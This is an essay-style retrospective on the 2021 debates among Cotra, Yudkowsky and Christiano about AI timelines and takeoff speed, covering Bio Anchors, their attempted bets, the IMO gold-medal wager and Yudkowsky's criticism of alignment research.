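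Cotra put most of the weight on the neural network anchors. For these, she assumed that the AI does about as much computation as a brain in each "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in a second. The *horizon* is how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. For a program that answers questions about a sentence, the horizon may be only the time it takes to read the sentence, but for one that runs a company it could be months. Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

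Suppose an AI does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, each training example takes 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), and training takes 100 trillion examples. Multiplying these gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for the medium horizon.

Cotra then assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Suppose the largest project of 2025 can afford 10²⁶ FLOP. It falls short by a factor of 300 million, or about 28 doublings. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms each contribute 0.4 of a doubling a year and spending contributes 0.5, which makes 1.3 in total. If spending reaches its limit in 2041, the project has gained almost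 21 doublings by then. It gains the remaining seven or so at 0.8 a year, which takes about nine more years, so it can afford the training in 2050. (This leaves out the limits Cotra put on how far prices and algorithms could improve.)

Her forecast combines all the anchors. For each year, she estimated the probability that a project could afford the training by then, and got about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because something other than computation, such as regulation, might delay it. She also thought the model understated the chance late in the century, because people would probably have found another way to build transformative AI by then.

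### Cotra's part in the September logs

Cotra spent some of the September debates explaining Christiano and Yudkowsky's views to each other. On 21 September, in the first log with all three, she suggested that the two men differed less about the technology than Christiano thought. Yudkowsky had previously said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was already improving itself, but that it could take a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She said two years was basically what Christiano believed, and asked both men how likely they thought the various speeds were.

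Christiano ruled out two hours because an AI that fast would have slower predecessors. Yudkowsky agreed, and disputed only whether an AI that needed two years would clearly come more than two years earlier. Cotra's question had led them to a specific disagreement within minutes.

Cotra also argued for her own positions, mostly siding with Christiano. When Yudkowsky said that big brains would have evolved much sooner if size was what mattered, she replied that evolution might not have favoured intelligence very strongly, so it could have taken a few million years even if size was the main factor. She asked whether anyone had calculated how long it should have taken, and he had no estimate ready. She also agreed with Christiano about regulation, and mentioned that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips. Yudkowsky said that this use would soon reach its limit, and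 she answered that her point was that nobody had stopped Google.

In the follow-up log, Cotra explained that Christiano thought the AI equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight had already happened. She also questioned Yudkowsky's consistency. He now seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, so she thought he should be more open to AGI coming from slow work on existing methods. He answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not need new materials to be the first that flew. His answer allows for AGI built from familiar parts, as Cotra's model assumed, but gives no way to estimate when it would arrive.

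### Yudkowsky's case against the method

During the September debate, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he had a roadmap that put AGI thirty years away. Four weeks later, he wrote out his objections to such forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), posted on LessWrong on 1 December. In it, he imagines a conversation between himself, some earlier forecasters and a character named OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report.

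The conversation begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had studied the retina and estimated that a brain does about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, so in the dialogue he predicts strong AI for around then. Supercomputers did reach it in 2008. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argues that the power available rises and the power needed falls, so the two must meet at some point, but Moravec can't say when because he can graph only the power available.

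The next forecaster, "Somebody on the Internet", says Moravec counted the wrong thing. This forecaster instead adds up the computation evolution used to produce the brain, gets 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky thinks this repeats Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that people find the computation comparison more convincing only because they know less about that difference.

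In the dialogue, OpenPhil's report likewise corrects Moravec, by estimating how much computation it takes to train a network. Yudkowsky asks whether the report happens to put AGI about thirty years away, and it does. He cites the writer Charles Platt's joking law that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years after the forecast.

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, OpenPhil says that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky responds by testing the model's assumption on the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, then a program using the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should be able to play Go at a professional level. He thinks that is absurd, because the methods of 2006 could not have made good use of the extra power. He argues that by 2050 researchers will have replaced current methods with ones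 that use computation differently. OpenPhil insists that its model fits the past very well, but when Yudkowsky asks how, he leaves OpenPhil's answer blank and notes that he can't predict what it would be.

A reader's comment about chess programs supports him. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware improved computing power by a factor of far more than a thousand, which suggests that hardware matters more. But no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015, so by that measure software matters more. Anyone who expresses progress in algorithms as a single rate has to choose between these comparisons.

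The Moravec precedent is weaker than it looks. Readers who checked his book found that he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. One of them quoted a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, still seven years away when Yudkowsky used Moravec as an example of failure. Moravec seems to have thought that human-level AI required fast enough hardware, not that it would arrive as soon as the hardware did.

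OpenPhil also raises an objection that Yudkowsky partly accepts. Yudkowsky has called the estimate both meaningless and obviously too late, and OpenPhil asks how he can know which way a meaningless number is wrong. He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says the method provides almost no information, and he separately thinks the date is too late because researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route to AGI, and later discoveries will give them better ones. He estimates that replacing evolution with current training methods had already cut the computation needed by a factor of ten billion, and that further discoveries would bring it closer to what a single brain uses. This is a reason to expect AGI before 2050, but he admits that it gives no good information about when.

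### Grandpa, the new kids and Humbali

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calls OpenPhil "new kids" and himself their tired grandpa. He was 42 but felt entitled to add ten years to his age because he had argued about AI in public since he was sixteen. He claims that people can now think about the future of AI without Moore's law graphs partly because he fought that battle for them. OpenPhil's leaders take their report "Very Seriously" and sometimes sound as though history began with deep learning.

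Yudkowsky also makes fun of himself. He includes a forecast he made as a teenager in 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI to surpass humanity, because Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and insisted on it. He also admits that he owned a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005". This is to his credit, but it means his long experience includes the same kind of failure he warns newcomers about, and he says only that he has learned from it.

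Yudkowsky gives the worst arguments to another character, Chris Humbali, who keeps asking him what happens if he is wrong. Humbali argues that Yudkowsky is more confident than OpenPhil because he packs his probability into fewer years, so the more he doubts himself, the further he should move towards OpenPhil's later date. Yudkowsky replies that being less sure of a forecast doesn't by itself make a later date more likely. His example is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which is far more spread out than his or OpenPhil's but gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Even Humbali finds that overconfident.

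That is a good argument against a mistake people really make. But Humbali then asks why Yudkowsky gives no weight to other people's opinions, and the answer is less satisfying. Yudkowsky says that he saw the importance of AGI years before others did and still thinks of himself as walking alone. If he ever starts to regard Humbali as an "epistemic peer", someone whose judgement is about as reliable as his own, he will let him know. He also says that Open Philanthropy's report did not change his estimate at all. He may be right to ignore a bad calculation, but Cotra had studied the question for longer than most people, and her opinion could be some evidence even if her method was poor.

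Yudkowsky is careful to keep Humbali apart from his real opponents. At the end, OpenPhil asks whether he thinks they argue like Humbali, and he says "Good heavens, no!" He adds that Open Philanthropy has stuck to the subject and behaved with more dignity than he has. But Humbali takes OpenPhil's side, and a reader who remembers only one tone from a very long essay may well remember it as Yudkowsky's answer to both. One reader found the essay hard to get through because of its deliberate condescension, and another thought it relied on a stupid character to make a weak conclusion look strong. Someone else defended the tone as useful information about how Yudkowsky thinks.

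### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on 23 December. According to MIRI's summary, his main points were that Moravec's forecasts look good in hindsight, that Cotra's report gives a soft upper bound rather than an exact date, and that she doesn't assume people will reach AGI by current methods.

The upper bound is the most important of these. Once a project can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will either do that or have found something cheaper, so new methods can only bring the date forward. The bound therefore already allows for much of what Yudkowsky said about future discoveries. But it holds only if brute force would work, and Yudkowsky had said it probably wouldn't. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly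 close to the GPT design probably would work, given enough computation and decades to refine it. He noted that Yudkowsky spent little of his essay on this disagreement, though it matters more than most of the essay's other points.

Cotra presented her result somewhat differently from Karnofsky, who reads it as a soft upper bound. In a passage he quotes, she says it is most reasonable to treat the probabilities as a rough central estimate, because the reasons to expect delay offset the reasons to expect a shortcut. A soft upper bound is easier to defend than a central estimate, but less useful to someone deciding when to be ready.

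He had a good answer about the 20 watts. He said he would take a forecast from power consumption seriously if AI kept improving as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level, and if no better measure was available. Unlike electricity, computation had such a record. Carl Shulman similarly argued in the comments on the dialogue that it made sense for forecasters to focus mainly on computing power, because the computing power applied to AI had grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour had grown by only a few. These arguments explain why someone would count operations rather than watts, though they don't show that a brain's computation is the right target.

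Karnofsky defended Moravec by comparing him with most people in 1988, who would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. By that standard, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive. But the standard is low, because Moravec would be at least forty years too early if AI arrived around 2060, Karnofsky's own median. Moravec's forecast looks better if Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner. In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away and that other people who had used the same report expected transformative AI within fifteen years.

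He also objected to portraying the report as Very Serious. Cotra had posted it on LessWrong as a draft and asked for comments, and it was still a set of Google documents.

### The forecast in 2026

Alexander had subtitled his original review "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". In 2026 he returned to the question in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and decided that Cotra had been right about almost everything except the date. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as her model implied, and her estimates of spending and hardware prices had been close. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and he put current opinion at anywhere from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

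He attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption about algorithms, which amounts to a gain in efficiency of about 30% a year. According to figures from Epoch AI, their efficiency had instead about tripled each year. Together with a few smaller errors in the same direction, this made the effective computation available for training grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In the example above, changing only the rate for algorithms raises the total from 1.3 doublings a year to about 2.5, and the project can afford the training in 2036 instead of 2050.

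Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, less than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can at a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the apparent rate differs by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy or hard for current methods. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while the leading AI companies were working on hard tasks.

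Alexander gives some credit for spotting this weakness to the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had noticed how little support Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had. Yudkowsky had also challenged the estimate with his Go example, which he used to argue that algorithms had improved far more than her rate allowed. He concluded that the whole model should be thrown out, but it now seems that a better estimate of this rate would have fixed much of the problem.

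Some of Yudkowsky's other expectations were less accurate. Alexander finds that no new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026. The main change was that around 2024 developers began giving trained models more computation to work through a problem, which Alexander doesn't count as the kind of break Yudkowsky meant. The scaling laws have mostly held, and progress has not stalled near GPT-4, though current systems aren't the exact GPT design Yudkowsky was talking about. Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better before 2050. Alexander thinks this was basically right, because deep learning succeeded early.

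The anchors are harder to judge. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that they can do tasks that take people hours, yet they are still not AGI. Alexander thinks this rules out the shortest horizon, and he doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years. But he says that removing every anchor except a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's result, which he admits could be luck.

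In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander is encouraged that this matches what many people now expect, but those people are also extrapolating from recent progress, so their agreement doesn't show that the date is right. If AGI arrives around 2030, it will be hard to argue that this kind of forecast never works, because the 2020 model would have been roughly right with a couple of inputs corrected.

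Alexander reports that Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, before the corrected figures came out, and he guesses that it is even earlier now. He does not mention Yudkowsky's essay as a reason. The earlier date isn't a sign that the essay persuaded her, because Yudkowsky asked people to abandon the method, and Davidson reached almost the same date by keeping it.

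## The search for bets and how the forecasts turned out

Christiano wanted to bet against Yudkowsky partly out of frustration. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano, and on 22 September 2021 Christiano replied that anyone who believed this ought to be willing to bet about something. Yudkowsky also hoped to find tests that would let effective altruists see, many years before the end, whether his view of the world or Christiano's was right.

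Forecasts are useful here because anyone can score them without knowing who made them. A reader who can't tell whether Yudkowsky has a deep insight into intelligence can still check whether an event he called likely took place. If an event happens that one person gave a 60% chance and another gave 20%, the outcome favours the first person by a factor of three. But this works only if the two people give clearly different probabilities to something that will be settled soon, and Yudkowsky and Christiano spent two months looking for an example.

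### Why so few bets resulted

Their first attempt at a bet, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, was the guess about a graph of chess programs' strength, but they couldn't settle it with the records they had. Two days later Cotra suggested picking a set of AI benchmarks and betting on how many would improve faster than their trends over the next two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on terms. He expected most benchmark trends to hold in the short run, partly because researchers aim at the benchmarks. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but it is also much harder to measure.

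Yudkowsky also expected that he and Christiano would both claim the same trends. Each thought his own theory was the normal one that fit the present, so each would forecast the next year by extending the graph. Yudkowsky imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people to far surpassing them. Christiano would call this a fine trend and offer to bet on it, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend.

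Yudkowsky then tried working backwards from the end of the world. He said that a $50 billion investment in a single AI model would make him feel he was living slightly more in Christiano's world, and that a $10 trillion investment would be a much stronger sign. Fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year would be another. He admitted that Christiano could win on these events but he could not, and that Christiano's theory didn't require them to happen by any particular time. In return, he asked Christiano to name events that would make him worry that Yudkowsky was right.

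Christiano named several possible tests, including an AI that could run a factory for building factories yet had little effect on the economy, and an AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. He also gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put this above 90%, but Yudkowsky gave the proof only about a 65% chance of coming before the end of the world if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it was within five years. By 24 September Christiano had decided an early proof would not surprise him much, so it was no longer a good test. Neither the proof nor the growth has happened yet.

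Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a clear disagreement that day when Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea improved AI by more than spending four times as much on computation would. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded that limit in 2017. Christiano found from the original paper that the transformer had matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computation for German and a tenth for French. He accepted this as evidence against his theory but didn't expect gains that large to continue as the field grew. He said it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain at translation by a factor of ten within a year.

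Yudkowsky advised getting someone to check the hundredfold figure, because surprising results in papers are often wrong. A reader later did, and found gains ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation. A bet on the next such idea could easily have been just as hard to settle. Yudkowsky said he felt increasingly optimistic that they were making progress, but they didn't agree on a bet.

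### EfficientZero

On 19 October Yudkowsky posted a graph of record AI results and said it struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". In early November he thought he had found much stronger evidence for his own view. A program called EfficientZero had apparently learned to play Atari video games well from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind had trained its own program, MuZero, on 200 million. If this was true, he wrote in Christiano and Yudkowsky, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI.

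The two programs had not reached the same level of play, so dividing one number by the other to get a 2,000-fold improvement is misleading. Shah found in the paper that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky reasonably objected that scores mean little and that the right question was how many frames an older program would need to catch up. Gwern estimated that the version of MuZero that reuses old frames would need about four times as many.

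Christiano thought the real gain might be larger than that, but he had no trouble with a factor of four. He guessed that progress on this problem had been about fourfold one year, twofold the next and fourfold the year after. A smaller academic group, not MuZero, had held the record before EfficientZero. Its program was better at predicting the game but lacked MuZero's method of searching ahead, and much of EfficientZero's gain came from combining the better prediction with that search. Beth Barnes heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried something similar before they cared about learning from little data, and had then ignored it for a while.

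Christiano also objected to how Yudkowsky was judging their forecasts. If Christiano gives each of ten possible surprises a 10% chance, he should expect about one of them to happen, so a single surprise doesn't refute him. If Yudkowsky thinks surprises are more common, he must give the unsurprising outcomes a lower probability than Christiano does, and his forecasts score slightly worse than Christiano's each time one of those outcomes occurs. Counting only the surprises leaves out these losses and makes Yudkowsky's record look better than it is.

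On 5 November Holden Karnofsky asked why the conversation hadn't stopped once the estimate had fallen to a fourfold gain. He had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming a jump of tens or hundreds of times. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view at all. He said a tenfold jump could start the kind of sudden takeoff he had in mind, but he thought it more likely that some step would go from impossible to expensive, perhaps because of an innovation that looked like a 20% improvement when first published.

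Three weeks later Christiano claimed some credit, saying that he had made the narrower predictions and that they had come true almost immediately. Yudkowsky answered, "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point." He said he had rushed back with exciting news without allowing for how authors make their results sound exciting. Christiano agreed that the point was small and that the size of the gain was still uncertain. He thought it was good of people to flag possible evidence without staking much on it.

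Christiano deserved the point, but Yudkowsky had a fair complaint about which events counted as evidence. When he asked what would seriously challenge Christiano's theory before the end was obvious to everyone, Christiano said it would be a big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. Learning Atari games quickly was at least a thousand times more neglected than Christiano expected anything close to transformative AI to be, so a jump there was only weak evidence against his theory. But Yudkowsky thought AGI might come from neglected research. He said that whenever he tried to name an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano expected.

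### Forecasts for 2024

Christiano answered that the situation wasn't symmetrical, because he expected to beat Yudkowsky on practically any category of predictions they could specify. He offered to give a median for any question about 2024. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator.

Christiano expected machine translation to be about as good as the work of a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could, and to cost roughly a cent a word, with Google probably well ahead. He warned that these forecasts would be easy to beat "because I'm not thinking". Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 already understood enough of what it read to translate very well if someone could find out how to use that knowledge, but he thought people might not notice this for a long time.

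By the end of 2024, general-purpose language models from several companies could carry on that conversation for far less than a cent a word. Christiano's forecast was about right on quality but much too high on price. Yudkowsky was right that the knowledge in such a model would be enough, and wrong to the extent he expected people to overlook it. But Christiano had also described starting from a large language model and training it further on translations, so the result is weak evidence of which of them understood AI better.

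Yudkowsky also asked about self-driving cars. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. Together, these forecasts imply a 60% chance (2/3 × 9/10) that neither would happen. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo carried paying passengers in only a handful of cities. Christiano's numbers were sensible, but Yudkowsky gave none to compare them with.

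Yudkowsky soon suggested that they look for disagreements about the past instead, which they could check. They then argued about whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant.

### The Olympiad wager

The only real bet came out of a November 2021 exchange about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which top school students have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win a gold medal within the usual time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

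Yudkowsky's estimate was originally for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public target for AI researchers. He then saw that the challenge required the AI's code to be public before the contest began. He called this a foolish obstacle and restated his forecast as more than 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He had spent less time on his number than Christiano had spent on his. Christiano asked him to name a higher number if he wanted more credit for winning and, after emailing him, decided to treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

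Christiano had competed at the 2008 Olympiad, and his stronger intuition was that its hardest problems would be very difficult for machines. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6. He thought gold was more likely because it sometimes takes only four solved problems, and an AI might get a lucky set. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest explained that existing algebra software could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry, and that in 2015 all five of the easier problems had been types that might suit a machine.

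Another reader said that most people in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. Christiano was uneasy about this. He would have preferred that Yudkowsky hold the more unusual opinion and that his own probability be closer to 50%.

In 2024 DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Christiano had said would earn Yudkowsky nothing. They solved four problems, but people first had to translate the questions into formal mathematics, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced gold-level results. An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Three former medallists graded its answers for OpenAI. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score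 under the same time limit, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded it. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed at problem 6.

Google's result met the terms as Christiano had written them, and Yudkowsky had dropped the demand for public code in 2021. One commenter thought at first that OpenAI's result didn't yet count under the terms, but called it close to a win for Yudkowsky. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and another commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed this. Yudkowsky had won, but Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which under his rule was problem 6 that year.

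How much Yudkowsky won depends only on the two probabilities. If one person thought a result was twice as likely as the other did, the result favors that person by one *bit* of evidence, and each further doubling adds another bit.

| Result by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who gains | By what factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | 1 |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | Christiano | 92 ÷ 84 = 1.1 | About 1/8 |

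If nothing else matters, a reader who had trusted the two men's theories equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, or 67%, and one who had favoured Christiano's by 4 to 1 should now favour it by 2 to 1. Even this shift is probably too large. Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight given to his views, but moved this to a footnote when someone objected that neither man had thought about the question for long. He agreed that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them rather than their theories of AI.

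A single bet of this kind provides little evidence. If the true probability was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, so he would need around twenty such bets to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano also wrote that these updates are slow going and that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio.

Both men had also called the result unlikely. One reader of their post had given it a 30% chance, and the gold medals support that reader's forecast over Yudkowsky's almost as strongly as they support Yudkowsky's over Christiano's. The OpenAI researcher who announced the company's result had been further off than any of them. In 2021 he predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

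### What the gold medals say about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would raise his hard takeoff estimate because a win would suggest that progress is limited more by how much engineering effort people choose to make than by gradual scaling. But he also listed reasons to ignore the result. Few people had worked on theorem-proving, there was no trend to extrapolate, and little money depended on it, so his theory made no firm prediction there.

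How the medals were won weakens the case for his second change. OpenAI attributed its result to general training methods and to letting the model think for longer, and denied using techniques specific to the contest. Gemini was a general-purpose model too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier models already had most of the required ability. Before the contest, Google had released a model that could solve one medium-difficulty 2025 problem when given four attempts, and came close on two easier ones. The medals therefore look more like the result of general progress in a crowded field than of a burst of effort in a neglected one.

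Luck also helped. A reader of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* calculated that 2025 was the first year in twenty in which five of the six problems were no harder than medium. Prediction market odds had still implied that gold was unlikely that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), found the results more alarming the more he learned, because general-purpose models had achieved them without tools and might improve just as much at other kinds of reasoning. He and Epoch AI disagree about how surprising the medals were, but neither describes a secret that one team found and the others missed.

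### Yudkowsky's hedged forecasts

Some of Yudkowsky's other statements in the logs were more tentative than they sound in summary. On 5 September, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said his "current suspicion" was that "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a GPT-6 "which is a true AGI". "Stack More Layers" is a joke name for making the same kind of network bigger. Releasing a model called GPT-6 wouldn't settle this, because OpenAI can give any model that name. His claim was also about size alone, and developers stopped relying on that when they added the training and longer thinking behind the Olympiad medals.

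That could count as a success for Yudkowsky, but on 24 September he had said more specifically that AGI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four, and that an accumulation of shallow ones would not be enough. When Christiano asked whether the transformer had been a big insight, Yudkowsky found it hard to say. If they couldn't classify an idea that well known, they would probably also have disagreed about whether training a language model to reason at length is a deep insight or a shallow one. In 2026 Scott Alexander judged that no change of the kind Yudkowsky meant had occurred.

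Yudkowsky was also reluctant to predict how governments would respond to AI. When Ngo asked him on 14 September, he replied, "Why would I be expected to know that?" He would say only that he was sceptical of hopeful stories that seemed to come from a nicer world, one that had responded differently to Covid (Ngo and Yudkowsky). Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's views ruled out the United States and China cooperating deeply on AI before it had caused any disasters, and Yudkowsky agreed, stressing "deeply".

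In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, and in 2024 the European Union adopted a broad AI law. This is more than the summary "governments won't prepare" would suggest, but it isn't deep cooperation, so Yudkowsky's actual forecast has held up. Someone who expected very little of governments for quite different reasons would have made the same forecast.

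### Why the main disagreement is still open

The evidence up to 2026 fits Christiano's account of how AI would improve better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano's theory depends on heavy investment in the line of research that leads to AGI, and so far the leading line of research has received heavy investment. The faster progress in algorithms that Alexander described in his review of Cotra's forecast also came year by year rather than in one leap.

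Yudkowsky can accept all of this. He expected benchmark trends to hold in the short run, and the nuclear pile in his analogy also changes smoothly until it becomes critical. He had also predicted that world output would grow at its usual pace, and it did, even as machines reached the standard of an Olympiad gold medal. But Christiano had given a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before growth reached 7%, so impressive mathematics in an ordinary economy was no great surprise to him either.

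Christiano's main forecast was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Neither has happened, and growth is still near 3% a year, so the forecast is unresolved. After Yudkowsky said that a four-year doubling was more likely if Christiano's view was right, Christiano tried to turn part of the question into a bet in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which the economy grew by more than 10% a year because of automation. He admitted the terms were unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

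The sooner AGI comes, the harder it is for Christiano's forecast to come true. Suppose output first doubles in a single year in 2031. For his forecast to hold, output must already have doubled over an earlier four years, such as 2027 to 2030. If it grows by 3% in 2027, it has to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years, which is difficult because factories and power stations take time to build. Christiano recognized this problem in 2021, saying that if AGI arrived within ten years, he expected a very fast takeoff, probably lasting about a year and very likely more than two months. He had always given about a 30% chance to the one-year doubling coming first, so that outcome would count against his theory without refuting it.

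## Objections to Yudkowsky's low opinion of other researchers' work

Yudkowsky's forecast of disaster depended partly on his opinion of the people trying to prevent it. An early and sudden AGI would be less frightening if researchers were close to knowing how to align it. He thought they had barely started, and said so in a transcript that MIRI published a few days before it published his first debate with Ngo.

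### The "vast desert"

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) is the transcript of an online question session from early September. Yudkowsky answered under his own name, while nearly everyone he had invited typed anonymously, so even MIRI could not tell who had asked what. When one of them asked how he felt about the growth of the AI safety community, he replied, "Very grim." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hardest problems. He said their work would be no use with a superintelligence, and that he could have told them the results before they wrote the paper. In his view, people like projects that are sure to succeed and end in a publication, and this preference rules out real research from the start. He thought more money would just pay for more poor work.

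Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, though he considered all of Christiano's ideas wrong. In his view, Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". Stuart Armstrong had helped state precisely the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Jessica Taylor had proposed an AI that picks at random from its better options, because the best one might be dangerously extreme. Beyond these and a few other ideas from MIRI, he saw a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

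Yudkowsky was no happier with his own progress. When someone asked how he would reassign the researchers if he were dictator, he first answered that he didn't know. MIRI wrote in its summary that he had no promising research ideas of his own that were likely to change the situation.

An anonymous participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this person expected AGI later than he did and thought alignment was easier, and said that he too valued solving small problems over decades. His low opinion of the field therefore follows largely from his beliefs about timing and difficulty. Research that needs thirty years is promising if AGI is fifty years away but nearly useless if it is ten years away. A researcher who doubts those beliefs has little new reason to think less of her own work because of the "vast desert" remark.

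Yudkowsky gave better reasons when someone put a specific proposal to him. Steve Omohundro, the one participant who let MIRI use his name, wanted computers to run an AI system only after checking a mathematical proof that it would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what theorem the proof would establish. People can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but he didn't think those errors were the danger.

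A commenter who worked at Anthropic had even less faith in such proofs and offered $1,000 for a much easier one, about how much a tiny change to one pixel could alter the output of a program that recognises handwritten digits. One person sketched a way to win, and another objected that nobody wanted to prove theorems of that kind. Researchers couldn't dispute the "vast desert" remark as specifically, because Yudkowsky didn't say which work he considered fake, pointless or predictable.

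### Adam Shimi's objection

In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote that Yudkowsky's dismissal of other researchers' work annoyed him, and so did "how seriously it seems to be taken here". He argued that because Yudkowsky and MIRI had founded the field, people gave them far more credibility than their arguments deserved. In his experience, researchers talking among themselves gave Yudkowsky and MIRI's view much less weight.

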